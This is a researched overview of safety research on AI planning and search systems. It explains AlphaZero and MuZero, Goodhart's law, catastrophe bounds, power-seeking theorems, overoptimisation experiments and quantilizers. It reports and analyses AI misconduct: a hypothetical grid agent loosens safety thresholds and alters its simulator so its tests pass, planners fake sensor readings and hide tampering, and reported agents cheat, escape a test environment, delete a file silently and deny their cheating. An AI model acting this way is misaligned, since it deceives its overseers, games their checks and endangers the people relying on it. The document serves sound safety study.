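# Research Agendas for Making Superhuman Planning and Search Systems Safe

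## How planning and search systems work

A planning system, or planner, is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting the results of several alternatives and comparing them. Satellite navigation, for example, estimates the journey time of many routes and displays the quickest. Chess engines compare moves in a similar way, and one of them, Deep Blue, beat the human world champion in 1997. Search is the process of generating and comparing candidate plans. A planner gets stronger when it can search more plans or when it wastes less of its search on bad ones.

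Planners matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a strong planner finds plans that nobody anticipated. That ability is the reason to build one, but it also makes the planner's behavior hard to check. Alignment researchers have proposed many ways to make planners safe, most of which change only one part of the planner.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) counts a system as a planner if it uses a model of the world to select actions that promote its objectives. Game-playing programs qualify, and some self-driving cars probably do too. Thermostats do not, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it uses the plan to choose what it does next. The definition does not require any particular algorithm. A system meets it if people can predict its behaviour well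 by treating it as something that models the world and picks actions for their results.

### The parts of a planner

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an electricity company that puts an AI agent in charge of developing and maintaining the software that runs its grid. If the agent is a planner, it needs a candidate generator to propose actions, such as rewriting the code that balances load between two substations or postponing an update. It also needs a world model to predict what follows from each action. This could be an engineering simulation of the grid or a neural network trained on years of logs. An evaluator then scores each prediction. In the example, the score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests.

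Two settings complete the design. The selection rule says how the scores determine the action, and the usual rule is to take the plan with the highest expected score. The horizon says how far into the future results count. Marklund and colleagues write the choice as a formula:

chosen policy = the π that maximises Σ ρ(o | π) · r̂(o)

Here π is a policy, a complete rule for how to behave, and o is an outcome. The world model gives ρ(o | π), the probability of that outcome under that policy, and the evaluator gives the outcome's score, r̂(o). The sum is over all outcomes.

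Suppose the score is minus the number of outages. Rewriting the load-balancing code gives an 80 per cent chance of two outages next month and a 20 per cent chance of ten, for an expected score of −3.6. Leaving the code alone means three outages a month for certain, for a score of −3. With a horizon of one month, the planner leaves the code alone. If the horizon is a year and the new code causes one outage a month after the first month, the expected total is 14.6 outages with the rewrite and 36 without it, so the same planner with the same evaluator rewrites the code.

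A planner is given a proxy objective, a goal that only approximates what its designers want. Marklund and colleagues write r̂ for this proxy and r* for what the designers actually want, which is too complicated for anyone to write down exactly.

### Why search needs guidance

Listing and scoring every plan works only for tiny problems. With 30 options at each move, a planner that looks four moves ahead has 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 lines of play to score, and one that looks eight moves ahead has about 656 billion. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, examined 70 million positions a second in 2017. At that speed, it would have needed more than two and a half hours to reach the end of every eight-move line. Maintaining a grid involves more than 30 possible actions and takes more than eight steps.

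*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a different approach, used by AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero's advantage came from its choice of which positions to examine. It examined only 80,000 a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and lost none of the 100 games the two programs played.

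A single neural network guides the search. Given a position, it returns a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win (the value). In the terms above, the policy is the candidate generator and the value is the evaluator. The programmers supplied the rules of chess, which serve as a perfect world model.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

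AlphaZero combines these parts through Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree with the current position at its root and possible continuations as its branches. For every move it keeps a record of how many times the search has tried the move, the average value found beyond it, and the probability the policy gave it. *AlphaViT* (2024), which describes a later game-playing system built on the same method, divides the procedure into four steps:

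1. Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising move at each position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it, which yields a value and a set of move probabilities.
3. It carries the value back up the path, adding one to the count of every move along the way and updating each average.
4. After a fixed number of such passes it plays the move at the root that it has tried most often.

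AlphaZero made 800 passes, called simulations, for each move during training. "Most promising" in step 1 has an exact meaning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the rule in a simple form, in which the program takes the move a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far for move a in position s, and P(s, a) is the policy's probability for that move. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy gives high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

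A small case shows the rule at work. Take c = 1 and a position with three moves after 16 tries:

| Move | Policy probability | Tries | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation goes to B, although the policy gave A twice the probability. Suppose this simulation finds a strong reply by the opponent and returns a value of −1. B's average falls from 0.20 to 0, its total falls to about 0.18, and the search returns to A. In this way the program spends most of its simulations on a few good lines while still trying the others occasionally.

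Averaging over many positions also lets errors partly cancel when a neural network misjudges some of them. Older chess engines assume best play by both sides and pass a single value up the tree, and Silver and colleagues point out that this carries the largest errors to the root. How a search handles its evaluator's mistakes matters a great deal when the evaluator is judging something less well defined than a chess game.

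Search also trains the network. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The first term pulls the predicted value v towards the actual result z. The second pulls the policy p towards π, the share of the search's simulations that each move received. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to work out, and the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips.

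### Planning without the rules

Nobody can give a grid agent the complete rules of a power network, let alone of the people who use it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans with a model it learns instead of rules it is given. One network turns past observations into an internal state. A second takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the immediate reward, and a third predicts a policy and a value from a state. The tree search runs on these internal states. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and it set a new record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

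The world model was trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves. Its internal states did not have to resemble a board or mean anything to a person inspecting them. This is efficient, but it leaves engineers with no direct way to read which events the planner predicts.

The quality of a learned model also limits how much search is useful. In Go, MuZero's learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect model, even in searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari games, the gains from longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the model was less accurate.

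A single number, the discount factor, sets MuZero's horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still affect its choices. On Atari, MuZero multiplies rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 231 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away about 5 per cent as much. In board games it applies no discount, so the final result counts in full from the first move. The horizon is separate from the search depth. A program that searches ten moves ahead can still choose a move for its effect on move 200, because the value at the end of each line of play estimates all later rewards.

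### The system that safe designs have to match

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, described how one might extend this recipe from games to the real world. He wanted a specific and powerful design as a benchmark for safe alternatives, because companies and governments will be under pressure to give up on safety if safe AI performs much worse than the best unsafe design.

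The design trains three systems in parallel:

- A policy and a value function learn roughly as AlphaZero's do. Tree search improves on the policy's choices, the policy learns to predict the best action the search found, and the value function learns to predict the search's own estimate.
- A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe next, given everything it has done and observed so far. It takes the place of the rules of the game.
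- A reward model learns from people. The system shows them sequences of actions with the observations it predicts, they give each sequence a score, and the model learns to predict the scores.

The people see the sequences the system rates most promising, so they spend their effort on the sequences the search is favoring. The system discounts future rewards only slightly, which gives it a long horizon. In use, it chooses each action by running tree search with the policy and value function. Christiano conceded that there were better ways to train the generative model and that many details were missing, but he thought it plausible that with very powerful networks such a system could decisively outcompete humans.

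In the grid example, the reward model would replace the count of outages. Engineers would rate predicted control-room readings for the coming months, and the planner would search for the actions whose predicted readings rate highest. Christiano considered the design unsafe, mainly because readings can look good to people while the grid is in poor shape.

### Search without a tree

AlphaZero and MuZero carry out explicit search, meaning that a programmer wrote the search procedure and anyone can print out the tree to see which plans the program compared. With a language model, an operator can search more loosely by sampling many answers to the same request, scoring them all and keeping the best. The model is the candidate generator, and the evaluator might be a set of software tests or another model. The gain can be large. If one answer in twenty is correct, a batch of 100 contains at least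 one correct answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but the operator benefits only if the evaluator can identify it.

Planning can also take place inside a neural network, without an external search procedure. A learned planner is a planning process that training produced inside a network without anyone programming it. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search on Atari to a single simulation, which leaves only the policy's first choice, the system still played well. They proposed that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. This result doesn't show that the network searches internally, since a policy can also play well by storing good responses to familiar situations. Carlsmith makes a similar point about language models, whose outputs alone need not reveal whether any planning went into them.

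The three forms can occur together. A grid agent might sample fifty code changes from a language model that plans internally as it writes, then run each change through an explicit simulation.

### What planners can do in late 2026

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This is different from a planner's horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the progress is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original chart. The November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended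 tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models also perform worse on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

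Mathematics has the most reliable evaluator, a program that checks every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. Because Alpöge guided the work, it is evidence of what a person and a model can do together. Neither this result nor METR's figures separate planning from knowledge or coding skill, but both show that AI systems can now sustain long chains of dependent steps when they have a reliable way to check whether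 they have succeeded.

### What "safe" means for a planner

A planner is safe if it pursues the goal its designers intended and causes no side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require and the designers did not want.

The grid agent can fail on either count. Marklund and colleagues describe a failure of the first kind. In their example, most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count, and then modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. These changes score well on the proxy objective but create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An example of the second kind would be an agent that makes the grid more reliable but takes over the billing department's computers to run its simulations, leaving the company unable to send out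 its bills.

This definition doesn't cover misuse. If the company's managers want to black out a rival's district and the planner arranges it, the planner has pursued the intended goal, and the managers are at fault. The definition doesn't cover usefulness either, but designers still have to consider it. An agent that does nothing has no side effects, but it leaves people running the grid as they did before. To meet Christiano's benchmark, a safe planner must come close to what the unsafe one could do.

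## Why stronger search makes a flawed objective more dangerous

Suppose an evaluator scores plans accurately, except that it gives one plan in a million a far higher score than any good plan deserves. A planner that compares 100 random plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of these overrated plans. A planner that compares ten million will almost certainly find several, and since it picks the plan with the highest score, it will act on one of them.

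Both planners use the same evaluator, but they differ in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly each one pushes towards the highest score. More pressure makes a planner more likely to reward hack, which means scoring highly on its proxy objective in a way its designers would reject.

### Controlling what the sensors show

Christiano expected his benchmark planner to fail this way. In the grid example, the planner can earn high ratings for its predicted control-room readings either by running the grid well or by controlling what the screens show. Christiano thought controlling the screens would be much easier because the real world imposes far more constraints. To run the grid well, the planner has to cope with storms and worn-out transformers, while a false reading only has to look plausible.

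Engineers could also check the planned actions and reject any that tamper with the sensors, but this works only while they understand what each action is for. Christiano doubted that people could do this check even for a planner of roughly human ability, which might cooperate with an outside attacker or copy itself to another server to arrange the tampering later. Obvious tampering gets a low rating, so the search favours tampering the engineers don't notice.

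People could instead rate whether they are still in control of the grid. Christiano objected that they can only rate whether they seem to be in control, which the planner could also fake. To rate how good the whole predicted future is, they would have to judge a world very different from their own through a narrow set of observations.

When people catch faked readings, they can give them a low score and add them to the reward model's training data. Christiano worried that such fixes would make tampering harder until the only method left was to overpower the people, after which nobody could add another fix. His argument is about very powerful networks and doesn't establish how strong a search must be before faking the readings becomes easier than doing the job.

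### Goodhart's law

The usual statement of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, distinguished four ways in which a measure can fail, mostly using height as a proxy for ability at basketball:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest proxy value also picks out noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, who was only 6 feet 3 inches.
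- Extremal: the link between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball because basketball players are tall.
- Adversarial: other people learn what the measure is and exploit it. Aspiring players lie about their height.

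Regressional errors are the mildest kind. The plan with the highest score is still the best choice, although it is probably worse than its score suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the expected gap between score and true value. If a plan's true value and the noise in its score are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a plan that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value about 2 points above average.

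Extremal errors can make the highest-scoring plan worse than an ordinary one. They are also harder to anticipate, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), because behaviour changes sharply once the search leaves the range of typical plans. A year of safe operation with a weak planner is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

The grid agent that modifies its own simulator is a case of causal Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) compares this kind of failure to a teacher changing students' grades, which does not improve their learning.

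Whether more optimisation does harm depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if the gap between the proxy and the goal has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are common enough, further optimisation becomes useless or even harmful.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because any proxy for human preferences leaves out many things and the gap can grow along each of them. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. By the same reasoning, nobody can measure the tail, and the proofs cover only certain families of distributions, so the mathematics makes their claim about the default plausible but doesn't prove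 it.

### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

One possible precaution is to have the system only write plans and let people carry out the ones they like. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that most of the danger would remain.

If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, many of the plans near the top would involve gathering money, equipment and influence, because these help with almost any hard task. Most ways of gathering them would harm people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them all. A system that searches for a plan that works would therefore probably return a harmful one, even if the system has no goal of acting on it. People could read each plan first, but they might not recognise the harm, and might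 have to read a vast number to find a good one.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that the same argument would apply to winning a game of chess, which programs do safely by search. The argument must start to hold somewhere between chess and taking over the galaxy, and Ngo saw no reason given for putting a cure for cancer on the dangerous side. Ngo also guessed that the argument fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 supports that guess. Other participants suggested that tasks are safer when they are isolated from the outside world, as mathematics is and running a power grid is not.

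The argument also assumes that the search is equally likely to find any workable plan. A language model trained on human writing mostly proposes plans like those people write, and a much smaller share of these may be harmful than of all workable plans. This is less reassuring the further the search moves from what people would write.

### A definition of catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues try to state the danger precisely. They define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two cases in which nobody has supplied any information about what people want:

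- An uninformed policy contains no information about the world or about people's preferences. If an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, the robot falls over and lies there. The best expected result from such a policy is the contemporary value, which is roughly the value of leaving things as they are.
- An uninformed objective contains no such information either, but a highly capable agent pursues it. The robot might maximise the output of an untrained network that scores camera images, and rearrange the world to produce whatever images score best. The best expected result is the primordial value.

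True rewards range from −1 to 1. Marklund and colleagues focus on situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They set a safety threshold between the two and count anything below it as catastrophic. On this account, catastrophe requires competence, and an incompetent agent like the robot on the floor does little harm.

The definition allows the threshold to be as high as the contemporary value, and at that threshold a robot that breaks a vase has caused a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later proposed a version that measures how catastrophic an outcome is. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which the world jumps to a random state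 at every step. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 99 may have broken a vase, while one that achieves 10 has undone nine-tenths of the benefits people had built up.

They chose not to measure from the best possible result, because an agent can fall well short of it and still improve things. The worst possible result is also a poor reference point, since only a malicious agent would aim for it. Agents can do harm without malice, as people do to animals when they clear a rainforest.

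### How much information a safe objective needs

Theorem 1 in the earlier paper sets a minimum on the information about people's preferences that a proxy objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the safety threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

D = t · log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b))

Here t is the safety threshold. The primordial term, b, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the underlying reward. Attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent can produce the easiest outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face.

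Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with an example. Suppose that 1 outcome in 100 is safe, and that outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will be possible. The designers have to fix the objective before they know which group that is. To be safe half the time, the objective must give the top score to a safe outcome in half the groups, compared with 1 per cent by chance. This requires at least 2.33 bits per group.

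With a threshold of 0.5, a primordial term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the minimum information is about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, about as much text as a short novel. If people supply the information by choosing the better of two outcomes, each choice provides at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 2.3 million choices, which a large company could collect.

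The true requirement could be much higher than the minimum, so a low figure doesn't show that safe objectives are easy to write. It does mean that the theorem presents no practical obstacle with these inputs. Marklund and colleagues have far larger quantities in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome of the grid agent's work, a full record of logs and requests, might take terabytes, and that designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. With the threshold still at 0.5, the formula gives:

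| Primordial term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.00001 | 1 in a million | 0.9 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3.4 trillion | 1 terabyte |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3.4 quintillion | 1 million terabytes |

The primordial term has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. For the total to reach a million terabytes with an attainability of one in a million, the primordial term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, which is possible only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The number of terabytes depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe record among all the others, not on the length of the record itself.

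The assumption that attainability is tiny is easier to defend, because an outcome is an exact record of everything the agent observes. If the sensor readings contain as much random noise as 62 coin flips, the chance of producing any one record is below 1 in 3.4 quintillion.

### Whether one judgement carries over to another

Theorem 1 also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Under this assumption, two year-long records of a power grid that differed by a single voltmeter reading would have to be judged separately. People don't value outcomes independently, and reward models are useful only because judgements about one case carry over to similar cases.

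Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and values are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching the easiest cell. For example, one cell might contain every record in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. If a capable agent could reach that cell half the time, the minimum would fall below five bits.

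Marklund and colleagues think generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. They assume that the world is deterministic and that an agent able to reach one outcome in a cell can reach all of them. A whole cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the minimum stays as high as before. Sensor noise breaks the second assumption, because two records that differ only in their noise have the same value, but the agent can produce only the one that matches the noise that occurs.

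Much therefore depends on how far human judgements carry over to the outcomes a powerful agent could reach, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of this question to future work. Their conclusion is most convincing for outcomes unlike anything people have judged before, and a stronger search reaches more of these.

Theorem 1 also assumes that people's preferences don't depend on which outcomes are possible. An example in the later paper by Marklund and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. People want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it. Both theorems concern an objective that designers fix in advance, so they don't cover an agent that keeps learning what people want. Theorem 3 shows that a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the contemporary value even with a poor objective.

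### Why many goals favour keeping options open

An agent with the wrong objective is more dangerous if it also tries to gain power, which here means keeping more outcomes within reach. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man to explain why an agent might do this. The character can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a piece of fruit gets it in four, so twice as many of these goals lead a value-maximising agent to stay alive as to die.

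A theorem from 2021 had shown this only for optimal agents that can observe their whole environment. Turner and Tadepalli removed both conditions. Their theorem requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning that for every goal that leads the agent to a smaller set of outcomes, n distinct rearrangements of that goal lead it to a larger set. At least n times as many goals therefore lead the agent to the larger set as to the smaller one. For example, the player in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves, so an agent that picks the move with the highest reward will choose something other than "down" under at least four times as many reward functions as it will choose "down".

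These ratios are not probabilities that a trained system will seek power. The proof weights every rearrangement of a goal equally, but developers don't choose goals by rearranging values at random, and training can leave a system with a goal other than its reward. The theorem also covers an agent that picks outcomes at random, which chooses a fruit two times in three despite having no preferences. Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that their result extends to real agents taking power from humanity. Maier and colleagues rely on power-seeking in their own argument, but acknowledge that critics such as David Thorstad dispute that it is inevitable.

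### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of what happens when optimisation pressure rises and the proxy stays the same. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers. A language model then wrote n answers to each request, and the experimenters kept the one with the highest proxy score. As n increased, the true score rose at first and later fell. The curve followed a simple formula:

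true score = d · (α − β · d)

The quantity d measures how far choosing the best of n answers shifts the results from the model's usual ones, and the constants α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks when d equals α / 2β. Gao and colleagues found the formula using n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. That sixtyfold increase raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so sampling is a slow way to add optimization pressure.

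Larger proxies and more training data led to higher true scores. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same d. Simple regressional noise alone can't explain the fall in the true score, because it would slow the improvement without reversing it.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n sampling, the true reward changes direction at most once as the number of samples n grows. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows the true reward to keep improving. Whether it changes direction depends on how the proxy reward relates to the true reward.

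*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a small language model on three sets of questions with known answers: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). It also tested a remedy in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. A large prediction error is treated as a sign that the answer is unusual. The selection procedure can subtract this error from the reward model's score, or ignore the score and pick the answer with the smallest error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

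| Questions | Reward model, best result | Reward model, 512 samples | Score minus error, 512 samples | Error only, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model picked a wrong answer more than 98 per cent of the time when it had 512 to choose from. Ignoring its score worked better than any way of using it. The language model had 3 billion parameters and the reward model was also small, so accuracy may fall by a different amount in the leading systems.

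### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models working as agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

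OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. The news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives a rate of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. It describes a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

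The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found cheating in every model it checked during its own cybersecurity tests. The cheating rates over 475 runs per model included 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These tests differ too much from Gray Swan's to show a trend. AISI said cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

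In Gray Swan's results, some of the most capable models cheated least, which fits that view and counts against any simple rule that better planners cheat more. The sampling experiments measured what happens when the same model searches harder against the same flawed objective, which Gray Swan's results don't show.

Cheating rates also include only the cheating that testers recognise, while Christiano was concerned about tampering that people fail to notice. Asking the models does not reliably reveal unnoticed cheating. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to them, and described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

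## Limiting how hard a planner optimises

If a flawed objective becomes more dangerous as search gets stronger, one remedy is to keep the objective but search less hard for the plan that scores highest. The planner misses some excellent plans but is less likely to choose one that only looks excellent.

### Satisficing

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. A satisficing grid agent might have a target of at most one outage a month. It would carry out the first plan it predicted would meet that target.

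The target doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent finds first. Loosening the sensors' safety thresholds also cuts the outage count, and the agent may find that plan before a real repair. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, discusses another objection. The agent could build a second planner that cuts outages by any means available, because maximising is a very effective way to meet a target.

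### Quantilizers

The post announced a more precise proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan a trusted source would produce. For the grid, the source could be the company's engineers. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 1 it copies the engineers, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

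Suppose people steering a robot by remote control make coffee in half their attempts. If the evaluator scores successes above failures, every attempt in the top quarter succeeds. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 would therefore make coffee every time, using only movements that people would make.

The limit on harm follows from the way the quantilizer picks. Let p(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so choosing only among them raises each one's probability to p(a) / q. All other plans get zero. If c(a) is the harm plan a does, and is never negative, then:

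quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1 / q) × expected harm of the base distribution

If q = 0.01 and one plan in a million in the base distribution leads to disaster, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 100 times that, or one in ten thousand. It reaches this limit only if all the disastrous plans score in the top 1 per cent. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is one in a million, the same as in the base distribution. A maximiser that considered every plan would be certain to choose a disastrous one if that plan had the highest score.

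The guarantee covers every possible kind of harm, so the designers don't have to list the harms in advance. No rule can keep this guarantee and do better than a quantilizer. A rule that gave some plan a probability above p(a) / q would break the guarantee if that plan were the only harmful one, and a quantilizer already gives the best plans that maximum probability.

### Taking the best of n samples

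Quantilizers are easy to approximate. An operator can draw 10,000 plans from the base distribution, keep the 100 with the highest scores and pick one of them at random. If the operator draws n plans and keeps the best k, plan a appears n × p(a) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in k chance of being picked. The expected harm is therefore at most n / k times that of the base distribution.

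Best-of-n sampling is the case where k = 1, so its limit is n times the base distribution's harm. Taking the best of 100 samples has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A cap on the number of samples is therefore a safety measure, although operators usually set it to save money.

The guarantee is only useful against rare harms. If one base plan in 50 is harmful, multiplying by 100 gives a limit above 1 on the probability of harm, which rules nothing out. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the reward model chose from 512 answers. Best-of-n sampling could do so badly there because wrong answers are far more common than 1 in 512, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

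### Finding a base distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their errors. Testing is a weak way to estimate them. If engineers review 1,000 plans from the base distribution and find no disasters, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the planner's chance of disaster could then be as high as 30 per cent. To support the one-in-a-million figure, they would have to review about three million plans and recognise any disaster among them.

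Lowering q also tends to make the planner appear to perform better while the risk grows unnoticed. *Embedded Agency* warns that the eventual failure may be sudden.

Difficult tasks require a smaller q, which weakens the limit on harm. If the engineers would think of a working plan only once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the limit on harm rises to a billion times the base rate. A quantilizer can therefore help only where good plans are much more common in the base distribution than disastrous ones. That is plausible for improving on what engineers already do, but less so for a task no person knows how to do.

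According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose the engineers' routine decisions are as likely to prevent a blackout as to cause one. The engineers do no harm on balance, but the formula counts only the blackouts they cause. A quantilizer could cause more blackouts without preventing more.

### Many steps

The guarantee weakens quickly if the planner applies the limit to each step separately. With q = 0.1, each step can make an action ten times as likely as in the base distribution. Over ten steps, a sequence can become ten billion (10¹⁰) times as likely, so one that the engineers would produce once in ten billion attempts could become certain.

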